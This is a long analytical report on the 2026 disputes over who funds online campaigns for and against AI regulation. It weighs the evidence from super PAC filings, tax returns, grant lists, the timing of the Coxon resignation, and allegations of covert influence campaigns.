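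However, a common operator need not have a sponsor. One bored person could run both sides of a fake argument as a joke. The best evidence on this possibility was who shared the posts. Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* reports that almost all the amplification came from people affiliated with Leading the Future, including Josh Vlasto, and that the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon also shared the content. A hobbyist who became popular would normally attract a wider mix of fans. But Vlasto might have shared a meme because he found it funny, without knowing who had made it.

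Obsolete reports that Johnston also found sexualised bot accounts named Melanie boosting posts linked to groups that Leading the Future backs. Anyone can buy bots to promote anyone else's post, so the bots don't show who paid for them. Fake followers would therefore have been weaker evidence than real ones.

Build American AI admitted in June 2026 that an outside vendor was behind the exposed accounts, Transformer reported. The admission confirmed the link, which had previously been inferred from timing.

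The admission leaves open what Build American AI had asked the vendor to post and whether its leaders saw the posts, some of which were menacing. Two weeks before an attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the "Jonathan Doomer" account responded to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". The account also boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage the cooling of their data centres. People who took it for a real critic of AI would have thought less of such critics.

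The Tech Oversight Project's headline goes further than this evidence. "False-flag", meaning that someone posed as an opponent, is a fair description if readers were supposed to believe "Jonathan Doomer" was real, but less so if the account was an obvious parody. A picture of a rifle is threatening but not quite a call to attack anyone. Leading the Future paid Build American AI, which used the vendor, but nothing public shows that the super PAC ordered these posts.

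Lorenz and Johnston were right about the accounts, so a reporter should take suspicions about Build American AI more seriously. But one confirmed case doesn't make close timing reliable evidence in general, because people rarely hear about the suspicious coincidences that investigators looked into and dropped.

### Did AI safety funders stage Coxon's resignation?

On the evening of 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused the company and his earlier employer, OpenAI, of racing to build superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His account had almost no previous activity, but the thread got more than 123 million views within 24 hours.

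Parker Thayer, a researcher at the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits, called it the start of a "well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. Ough (2026) reports in *Welcome to the AI doom wars* that Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, replied that the groundwork for "this psy op (for lack of a better term)" had long existed. David Sacks made a similar case on the *All-In* podcast and suggested Coxon might have joined Anthropic already planning to leave.

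Alexander Muse, a conservative commentator, set out the evidence in detail in the newsletter Amuse on X. At 7:46 pm, 18 minutes before Coxon's thread, The Wall Street Journal posted an exclusive about the resignation. Muse infers that someone arranged a briefing and that the Journal published early by accident.

The Journal's timing shows that the resignation was planned, but Coxon could have contacted the reporter himself, as people who leave a company in protest often do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a launch staged by funders would include an advance briefing 95% of the time and a whistleblower acting alone would arrange one 70% of the time. Learning of the briefing would then raise the suspicion that funders were involved from 5% to just under 7%.

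Muse also finds it suspicious that three professional advocates quoted the thread within 15 minutes, two of them within ten. They were Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Their organisations work on the risks of AI or on laws to reduce them. Muse asks whether all three happened to be watching a dormant account on a Tuesday evening.

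The Journal's early story may explain the quick reactions to the thread, though the accusers treat the two as separate clues. The story had been out for 18 minutes when the thread appeared, so anyone who follows AI news for a living could already have been looking for Coxon's own account of the resignation. Kokotajlo is also a former OpenAI employee and may have known Coxon.

When tens of thousands of people share a thread, the earliest are likely to be those with the closest professional interest in its subject. The example of quick reposting, with 90% for paid creators and 60% for unpaid ones, fits this case well, though the 60% could reasonably be even higher for someone whose job is to campaign on AI.

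Townhall (2026) adds that Max Nadeau was the 14th person to share the thread, about 27 minutes after it appeared, by Muse's account. Nadeau works on AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, which distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Fourteen quote-posts in 27 minutes is slow for a sophisticated operation with allies ready to share, although a planner might have relied on only a few well-known people.

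The funding is real, but it is weak evidence about this thread. Muse cites the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant recommendations of $516,000 for Encode AI and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, plus $505,000 for the AI Futures Project in 2024. He also lists $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute but doesn't explain how the institute relates to the AI Policy Network, where Wildeford works. Jaan Tallinn, the donor most closely associated with the fund, and Moskovitz are both investors in Anthropic.

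These grants support organisations whose public purpose is to warn about AI or campaign for rules on it. Their staff would probably have shared Coxon's thread whether or not a donor wanted them to. A few donors fund much of this field, so nearly any group of early sharers from it would have had some financial connection to those donors. The grants justify mentioning Tallinn's and Moskovitz's interests when describing these groups as independent, but they are weak evidence that either man arranged a resignation. Muse concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

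The scholarship is even weaker evidence. In 2022, Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, gave Coxon about $20,000 through a programme for students interested in the long-term future. People who worry about AI are more likely both to apply for such a scholarship and to resign from an AI company in protest, so the two would often go together even if nobody had planned anything. The payment came four years before the thread, and nobody has produced evidence that it came with conditions about what Coxon should later say. Muse agrees that the scholarship fits "either story".

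Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence five days before the resignation, and Sanders cited Coxon the morning after it. This timing is weak evidence of planning, because a resignation at nearly any time that autumn would have come soon after some bill, letter or incident involving AI. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter in July about slowing development, and AI was in the news almost every week. Even Sacks says he doesn't think Sanders planned it.

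The television host Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with "any third parties" on coming forward, and Coxon answered "Not at all." The denial deserves some weight, though someone who had taken part in a staged launch would probably have said the same. It also covers unpaid help. If Coxon had asked a friend at an advocacy group to look over his draft, his answer would have been wrong even though nobody had paid him.

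The thread could also have reached so many people without a paid campaign. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with earlier resignations. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Since then, public opinion had turned against data centres, with at least 71% of people in two polls opposing one in their area. Current Anthropic employees also backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, did so 83 minutes after the thread appeared and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Anyone planning a campaign would have had to involve these employees or predict what they would do, so it is simpler to suppose that they agreed with Coxon.

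Lichtenberg also describes information cascades, in which people copy a visible reaction because so many others have already joined in. The first accounts to share a post can then greatly affect how far it spreads. Calvin, Wildeford and Kokotajlo may therefore have helped the thread succeed without anyone asking them to.

Obsolete argues more broadly that if paid campaigns could produce 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a much better image. This is a good argument against the claim that donors bought the views. It doesn't rule out a staged start, because a planned announcement can still attract millions of people who don't know it was planned.

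The evidence therefore supports the claim that Coxon prepared his announcement with a newspaper and that people who already worked on AI risk helped to spread it. It barely changes the probability that a funder arranged or paid for the announcement.

### Did industry groups drive the backlash?

The other side of the dispute made a similar accusation. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts from X with keyword searches and AI tools, and identified dozens of accounts criticising people who warn about AI. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including the claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon's resignation.

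Johnston concludes that a network of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives generated and amplified much of the criticism. He names Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast and a dark-money group called Alliance for the Future. He also acknowledges that people with no known ties to the industry, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, posted heavily, as did a few commentators on the left who dismiss fears about AI as industry hype.

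Johnston's data are in one respect better evidence than the early reposts of Coxon's thread, because the source is clear when an industry group posts from its own account. The data therefore give good support to the claim that industry groups and their allies took part in the backlash on a large scale.

The claim that they drove it is harder to establish. A keyword search for attacks on AI safety may turn up many people with industry ties whether or not they drove the criticism, because the best-known critics of regulation often work in the industry or invest in it. To measure their influence, a researcher would need to sample Coxon's critics broadly and trace who copied whom. It would support Johnston if most people first met the "doomer cult" argument in a post by an investor, and count against him if the argument spread equally fast among people who followed none of these accounts.

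Like the quick reposts, the sudden increase after 8 September is weak evidence, because unpaid critics would have reacted at about the same time as paid ones. The thread had over 100 million views, which gave people who disagreed with it a reason to respond. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay on slowing AI development, and Johnston himself says the essay probably explains the attacks on METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

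The White House reposted a Pentagon account's statement that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Supporters of the president who repeated such lines could have taken them directly from the government's public posts.

Financial ties should count equally on both sides. Calvin works for a group with a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Vlasto co-leads a super PAC with money from OpenAI's president and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Both men campaign openly for a living. Their pay doesn't show that anyone paid for a particular post, let alone that unaffiliated people who made the same argument took money.

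Readers may still want to know about such ties when they aren't obvious. Townhall, for example, embedded a post by Jordan Schachtel arguing that Coxon had spent less than two months at Anthropic. The article doesn't mention Schachtel's role at Innovation Council Action, though he may not yet have held it in September. His evidence about Coxon's dates could be right whether or not he held that role.

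The two accusations start from different records. Build American AI had admitted three months earlier that one of its vendors ran anonymous accounts, and it had offered creators money through an agency. A reporter might reasonably start with a 20% probability that it was secretly paying for some of the September posts, and a 5% probability that safety funders had staged a resignation. If quick reactions are 1.5 times as likely when either accusation is true as when it is false, the probabilities rise to 27% and 7%. These numbers are invented too, and the gap between them comes almost entirely from the June admission. It would be unfair to apply the 20% figure to Andreessen Horowitz or Alliance for the Future just because they oppose the same regulations.

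Johnston writes that the accusation of running a paid influence campaign fits the accusers as well as their targets. He is right about the evidence from timing and funding, which is about equally weak against both. His employer, The Midas Project, campaigns against the AI industry's conduct, and Muse and Thayer oppose the regulation that Coxon's supporters want, so each side had a reason to find the other's behaviour suspicious.

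Muse says his theory could be tested with the messages that put Coxon in touch with the Journal's reporter and any records showing that the three advocates knew when the thread would appear. Even those records might show a favour between friends rather than a payment. Comparable evidence about the backlash would be a brief sent to commentators before they posted, or an invoice from one of them to an industry group.

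## What grant records and official filings can show

Official filings and grant lists can prove that money moved from one organisation to another, but they rarely show whether it reached a creator. Leading the Future had to name its donors and report its $500,000 gift to Build American AI. No public filing shows what Build American AI paid its marketing agency, or what the agency paid anyone to post. People on every side of the AI debate have filled gaps like this with guesses, often starting from accurate records.

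### What each record contains

| Record | What it names | When it appears | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super PAC's report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) | Donors and recipients of more than $200, with dates and amounts | Monthly or quarterly in an election year | What a recipient did with the money |
| Nonprofit's annual tax return | Income, spending, grants and largest contractors | Often close to a year after the year it covers | Usually the donors' names |
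| Lobbying report | Lobbyist, client, issues and sums | Every quarter | Most payments for messages to the public |
| Foreign-agent register | Agent, foreign client, contract and payments | On registration, then every six months | Anyone who ignores the duty to register |
| Platform's advertising library | Advertiser, approximate spending and views | Usually within days | Creators' paid posts, unless someone also pays to promote them |
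| Funder's grant list | Recipient, amount and purpose | When the funder chooses | Unpublished grants, and whom the recipient pays |

Super PAC reports are the most useful because they cover both income and spending. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used them to calculate that Leading the Future and the rival Public First network had spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. Of that, $21.3 million went on supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI law. Nobody could do the same calculation for paid posts about a bill.

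Most tax-exempt organisations must file a tax return, Form 990, every year, but these returns become public late and usually don't name donors. According to ProPublica's *Building America's Future*, the conservative nonprofit of that name reported $99.9 million in contributions for 2024. Shaw (2025) wrote in December 2025, more than a year after the presidential election, that the newly filed return showed an anonymous donation of about $74.5 million, roughly three quarters of the total.

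Donor names missing from one filing sometimes appear in another. Political Wire's *Tax Filing Reveals Donors Behind Trump Library* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that Donald Trump's library foundation left its donors out of its tax return, but that a document it gave the state of Florida contained information about who had provided $57 million. Private foundations must also list their grants in their tax returns, so a foundation's return may show a grant whose source is missing from the recipient's return.

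Lobbying reports are less helpful. On the American form, *Lobbying Report*, filers give a quarter's income or expenses and the issues involved. The form mainly covers contact with officials, so a firm that pays a creator to make a video for the public generally doesn't have to list the payment. The foreign-agent register is meant to cover people who try to influence American opinion for a foreign government, but people who want to hide that work are the least likely to register. In the 2024 case of a Tennessee company that paid right-wing influencers, prosecutors charged Russian state media employees with conspiring to violate the registration law.

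Funders choose whether to publish their grants. Coefficient Giving publishes its grants, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the grants it recommends to donors. The same money can appear under different names in different lists. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the centre's funders. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, part of a database of AI safety grants, lists Jaan Tallinn, who gives through the fund. Adding these entries together would probably count some gifts twice.

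### From Leading the Future's donors to a creator

The money behind a lifestyle video about American AI would pass through four steps:

1. Donors gave to the super PAC. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows $50.1 million in contributions between 15 August and 31 December 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each, and the AI company Perplexity gave $100,000.
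2. The super PAC gave $500,000 to Build American AI on 9 October 2025. The report describes the payment as a "donation" and gives no other purpose.
3. Build American AI hired the agency SM4. The evidence for this is an SM4 employee's statements to WIRED and a briefing document for creators.
4. SM4 paid a creator. The evidence is the creator Melissa Strahle's edited caption, which names Build American AI as the partner but doesn't mention SM4 or a price.

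The public record stops after the second step. Disclosure is also slow, since the super PAC filed its report on 30 January 2026, 113 days after the gift.

Even a complete record of payments couldn't show whose money reached a creator, because Build American AI can mix money from several sources in one account. It probably had sources other than the super PAC, whose $500,000 gift would cover at most 5% of the $10 million or more that the group had planned to spend on advertising. The ads that collected sign-ups had already cost at least $500,000 by early March. If the super PAC's 2025 donors had instead supplied all the money in proportion to their gifts, a $5,000 video would have cost Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans about $2,495 each and Perplexity $10.

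The rest could have come from later gifts by the super PAC, which would have to disclose them in its 2026 reports, or directly from companies and executives, whom Build American AI doesn't have to name. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of the network's money, still described the nonprofit's funding as "not publicly reported" in November 2026.

Build American AI's 2026 tax return may reveal more. If the group uses the calendar year, the return is due in May 2027, or in November with an extension, more than a year after the videos appeared. It must name the five highest-paid outside contractors that received more than $100,000 each. For SM4 to be listed, its fees and the payments to creators would together have to exceed that amount, which is the price of 20 videos at $5,000 each. The creators would not be listed, because SM4 paid them.

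Contractors' names can be useful evidence, as in the case of the Digital First Project, which Nathan Leamer ran before becoming director of Build American AI. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* examined the project, which Leamer said was part of a nonprofit called American Resolve. American Resolve's returns show $505,000 in donations from unnamed sources in 2022. The nonprofit spent $266,405 that year, three quarters of it with Targeted Victory, the consulting firm that had set it up.

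Meta had hired Targeted Victory to campaign against TikTok, and Digital First later ran ads against TikTok. Meta may have paid for those ads too, but the returns list no donors. They do support Transformer's narrower suggestion that American Resolve channeled money to the consultancy.

### Mistakes in reading the filings

Reporters and watchdogs sometimes get the filings wrong. NOTUS wrote that Leading the Future gave "$5 million each" to two super PACs "and the advocacy arm Build American AI", which sounds as though the nonprofit also received $5 million, but the filing shows it received $500,000.

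Campaign Legal Center (2026), in a complaint to the FEC, put the network's funding at over $125 million. The gifts it lists add up to $125.1 million: $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz, $25 million each from its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million from the Brockmans and $100,000 from Perplexity. But the super PAC's report lists the founders to show how the firm's gift is divided between its partners, and doesn't add those lines to the total. The complaint therefore appears to count $50 million twice. Without the duplicate, the total is $75.1 million, the same figure Citation Needed gives for Leading the Future.

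Citation Needed seems to make a smaller mistake of the same kind by counting $5 million twice. Its combined figure of $80.8 million for the network includes $5.5 million raised by Think Big, an affiliated super PAC. According to NOTUS, Think Big raised that $5.5 million in late 2025, and $5 million of it came from Leading the Future.

### Payments through new companies

A super PAC must report whom it pays, but readers may not recognise the name. Campaign Legal Center found that Think Big had sent 96.8% of its spending, about $6.5 million, to Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission, the network's super PAC for Republican candidates, had sent 94.4% of its spending, about $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were formed in Delaware on 30 October 2025, used mail centres in Nevada as addresses and had no website. American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge for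 television ads, text messages, website work and bank fees.

The complaint alleges that the two companies are shells that hide the real suppliers. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* argues that a committee using such a shell must report the suppliers behind it. The pattern is suspicious, though consultants might also set up a new company to serve a new client. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies by late October. It also says that Leading the Future didn't respond to a request for comment.

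The allegation may stay unresolved for a long time, because without a quorum the FEC can't open an investigation or impose a penalty, as NOTUS reported in May 2026.

The complaint does not suggest that this money went to creators. But if one of these super PACs did pay a creator through Lantern or Summit Ridge, its report would show only the payment to that company. The stated purpose of a payment can also be vague. For example, Leading the Future paid one consultancy $147,377 in October 2025 for "management consulting / bank fee / subscription / travel".

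### Public First Action

Public First Action wants stricter rules for AI companies than Leading the Future does. Like Build American AI, it is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors, and much of what is known about its funding comes from one donor, Anthropic. The company announced a $20 million gift in February (Anthropic, 2026) and another $20 million in July. An announcement by the payer counts as confirmed funding, but The Texas Tribune rightly describes the first gift as "self-reported".

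Most of the group's money seems to come from donors other than Anthropic. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported the group's own total at the end of June, when Anthropic had given only the first $20 million, so other donors had given at least $60 million. After the July gift, the total was at least $100 million, and Anthropic's share was at most 40%. Anthropic helps fund the group, but it would be wrong to describe all of the group's spending as Anthropic's.

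The super PACs tied to Public First Action do have to name their donors. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found that one of them, Public First PAC, raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees. Sledge reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. These are personal gifts, as the Brockmans' were.

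Anthropic says its $40 million gift to Public First Action is for public education and policy work and can't be used to influence any candidate's election. But the gift could free up other money for elections. If the group had planned to spend $10 million from other donors on education, it could use Anthropic's money for that work and spend the $10 million on elections, as far as the law allows. The group could also use the gift to pay creators for videos about AI policy, since those would count as public education. The records don't show whether it has done so.

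Public First Action's largest known donor, Anthropic, chose to identify itself, but the donors of some $60 million are still unnamed. Build American AI's funding beyond the $500,000 is also unknown. Sometimes even a group's own partners don't know who funds it. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported that some child-safety groups left the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition when they realised OpenAI was funding it.

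### Do Tarbell's grants buy alarming journalism?

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism gives grants for individual stories and pays the salaries of reporters it places in newsrooms. Manifund's database shows that the center has received about $26 million since 2022, 89% from Coefficient Giving and 8% from Tallinn.

Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* says the Tarbell Center pays an average of more than $7,600 for each article it supports, citing Tarbell's public accounts. It concludes that this money buys coverage that treats AI as "a slow-motion apocalypse". The average is plausible, because *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) lists grants of $1,000 to $20,000.

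However, an average price doesn't show what the money buys. Roush says the grants can cover any reporting cost, including the journalist's time. Over a two-month investigation, $7,600 comes to $3,800 a month before travel costs. The figure would support Dossier's conclusion if Tarbell paid more for frightening articles than for reassuring ones, but Dossier doesn't compare the two.

Dossier itself reports that Tarbell says its donors aren't involved in the journalism and its staff don't see or shape a story before publication. A panel scores the applications, and every funded story must disclose the grant. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told the Washington Examiner that fellows and their newsrooms "maintain complete autonomy" (*Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*).

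Dossier argues more convincingly that a funder doesn't need to edit articles if it can choose which ones to pay for. The Tarbell Center's choice of subjects gives this some support. On its fundraising page, *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts*, the centre says it wants reporting on "current & future harms from frontier models", the inner workings of AI companies and lobbying over AI policy. Such reporting will mostly be critical. But the June 2026 round also invited explainers and articles about AI in China, which need not be alarming.

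The selection panel is also less independent than the rules imply. Creative Writing News lists five judges, one of whom edits Transformer, which Tarbell publishes. Another, Casey Newton, co-hosts *Machine Gods*, a new NPR podcast. In October 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) first reported a much larger Tarbell programme. The programme's first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). There is no evidence that Newton was involved in awarding the grant, but Tarbell could easily remove the doubt by publishing who made the decision.

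A fair test of Dossier's claim would compare the stories Tarbell funded with the proposals it rejected, or a reporter's articles before and after a grant. If Tarbell were paying for alarming coverage, either comparison should show a visible difference, which might not appear if its grants only gave more time to reporters who were already worried.

These grants differ from undisclosed sponsorship because the funded articles disclose them. Dossier opens by describing the line at the end of those articles that names Tarbell, then claims that readers have "no way of knowing" that a donor's foundation was behind the story. This is partly right, because the line names the intermediary and not the original funder. According to the Washington Examiner, one NBC article also named the Future of Life Institute as a funder of Tarbell. That was accurate, but readers might have thought the institute was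 the main donor, while Manifund's database attributes only about 1% of Tarbell's money to it.

### ControlAI and the Sanders bill

Within five days of each other in September 2026, politicians in Washington and London proposed bills to ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the American one. Ji (2026) wrote that the American bill had been "drafted in London" by ControlAI, which sponsored the SciShow episode.

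On 9 November Ji corrected the headline. TIME, the article's own source, had reported that ControlAI "wrote the U.K. bill and consulted on the U.S. one", and WIRED had reported that the group's American division "provided input". The difference between drafting and consulting matters because whoever drafts a bill chooses its wording, while a legislator may consult many organisations and ignore most of their advice.

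The correction left in place a description of ControlAI as "now drafting national legislation in two countries". Ji also had to correct a claim about secrecy. The British bill's official page doesn't mention ControlAI, but the bill's sponsor, Alex Sobel, had thanked the group in the House of Commons. Ji still objects that neither sponsor disclosed in press materials who wrote the text. That is a reasonable criticism of the British bill, which ControlAI did write.

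Official filings show little about who funds ControlAI. Its British company files its accounts as a very small business, so they don't show its income or funders. Its American arm is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. The Guardian and WIRED identified Tallinn as a supporter, but neither gave an amount. According to Ji, Tallinn also attends Anthropic's board meetings as an observer.

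Ji argues from these connections that the American bill would favour Anthropic, because its definitions would cover developers who release their models for anyone to modify. That may be a flaw in the bill, but it doesn't show that Tallinn paid for the flaw or that ControlAI wrote it. Tallinn had publicly signed a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025, so the simpler explanation is that he supports groups that share his aims. A ban would presumably also restrict Anthropic's future models, so protecting an investment in the company would be an odd reason to support one.

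### The claim that China pays opponents of data centres

In spring 2026 several American investors and officials claimed China was paying local opponents of data centres. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said some of the opposition was "foreign-sourced dark money". Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who is investing in a huge data centre in Utah, accused the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah and the consultancy Elevate Strategies of working for the Chinese government. Both organisations denied it, according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, a report by NPR.

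NPR checked the nonprofit's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 for 2024, roughly the same as in each year of the past decade. An employee said O'Leary had claimed that millions of dollars were flowing to the group, but its reported 2024 revenue was too small to include that much.

The dispute over O'Leary's data centre took place in 2026, and the tax return covering that year didn't exist yet. The records NPR could check would not have shown a gift made that spring or payments to individual activists. The tax record therefore weakens the accusation but doesn't rule it out. O'Leary's own evidence was weaker still. He said his staff had examined IP addresses, which identify internet connections but can't show who paid the people using them. He didn't respond to NPR's requests for comment.

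The claim has some basis in fact. In June, OpenAI said it had banned a group of accounts, probably run by a private Chinese company working for provincial governments, that had used ChatGPT to write posts against data centres. The operators had posed as Americans. OpenAI also said the posts attracted little attention and that the debate predated them. This covert campaign doesn't show that anyone in China paid a Utah nonprofit.

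Darren Linvill, who studies foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, said he couldn't rule out secret payments to influencers but had found little sign of a coordinated effort. He also saw no need for one, since plenty of real people already opposed data centres.

### Who funds the accusers

All three accusations above infer from a funder's interest that someone else is insincere. The accusers have funders and interests too. O'Leary was planning to build a data centre. Jordan Schachtel, the Innovation Council Action adviser, publishes Dossier, whose article on Tarbell doesn't mention his advisory role, though he may have taken it up later.

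If paying for a journalist's work were enough to discredit it, Dossier's argument would count against Schachtel's own articles even more than Tarbell's, because Tarbell's main donors are public and Innovation Council Action's are not.

Filings reveal very little about Innovation Council Action. It launched in March 2026 with a claimed $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no public record of election spending, gifts to other political committees, or ads on Google or Meta. A spokesperson said earlier reports about the group's spending and structure were accurate.

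The empty search doesn't show that the group was inactive, because those records would not include payments to an agency such as Urban Legend for posts about policy. For the same reason, the search result neither supports nor weakens Model Republic's later inference that the group was connected to several of the agency's campaigns. The group's tax return might eventually name the agency as a contractor.

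The same limits apply to The Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic, and to the Capital Research Center, whose researcher called Jacob Coxon's resignation a public relations operation. Both are nonprofits whose tax returns can show their income, spending and senior staff pay, but generally not their donors. Anyone who suspects that AI safety donors fund The Midas Project's investigations can search those donors' grant lists for its name. For the Capital Research Center, the equivalent check is to search the tax returns of conservative foundations. Finding nothing is only weak evidence that a donor gave nothing, because donors can give through an intermediary fund, which is then listed as the source.

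Transformer also has an interest. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* page says that it belongs to the Tarbell Center and gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, but that its funders have no say in what it publishes. Coefficient Giving's main donor has invested in Anthropic, so a reader might reasonably suspect Transformer of being harder on OpenAI's allies than on Anthropic's, but it also criticised Public First Action for using Anthropic's money to attack "Big Tech".

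Transformer reported that Leading the Future gave Build American AI $500,000. Anyone can check that figure against the super PAC's own filing, which shows the same sum, so Coefficient Giving's money has no bearing on whether it is correct. Campaign Legal Center, which works for stricter campaign finance law and has less of a stake in AI, seems to have overstated the same super PAC's funding by $50 million, so having less of a stake did not make it the more accurate source.

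An accuser's interests are a reason to check the evidence, because they affect what the accuser looks for, what they leave out and how far their claims go beyond the documents. Those interests matter most when nobody else can see the evidence, as with an anonymous source or an unpublished list of payments. When an accuser publishes the filing or the link, readers can judge the evidence, and a reply that only names the accuser's donors doesn't answer the accusation.

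Investigators' interests also affect which cases come to light. The Midas Project mainly investigates AI companies and their allies, while the Capital Research Center has looked for funding behind their critics. Even if both published only accurate findings, a reader who followed just one would get a distorted idea of which side pays more people to speak.
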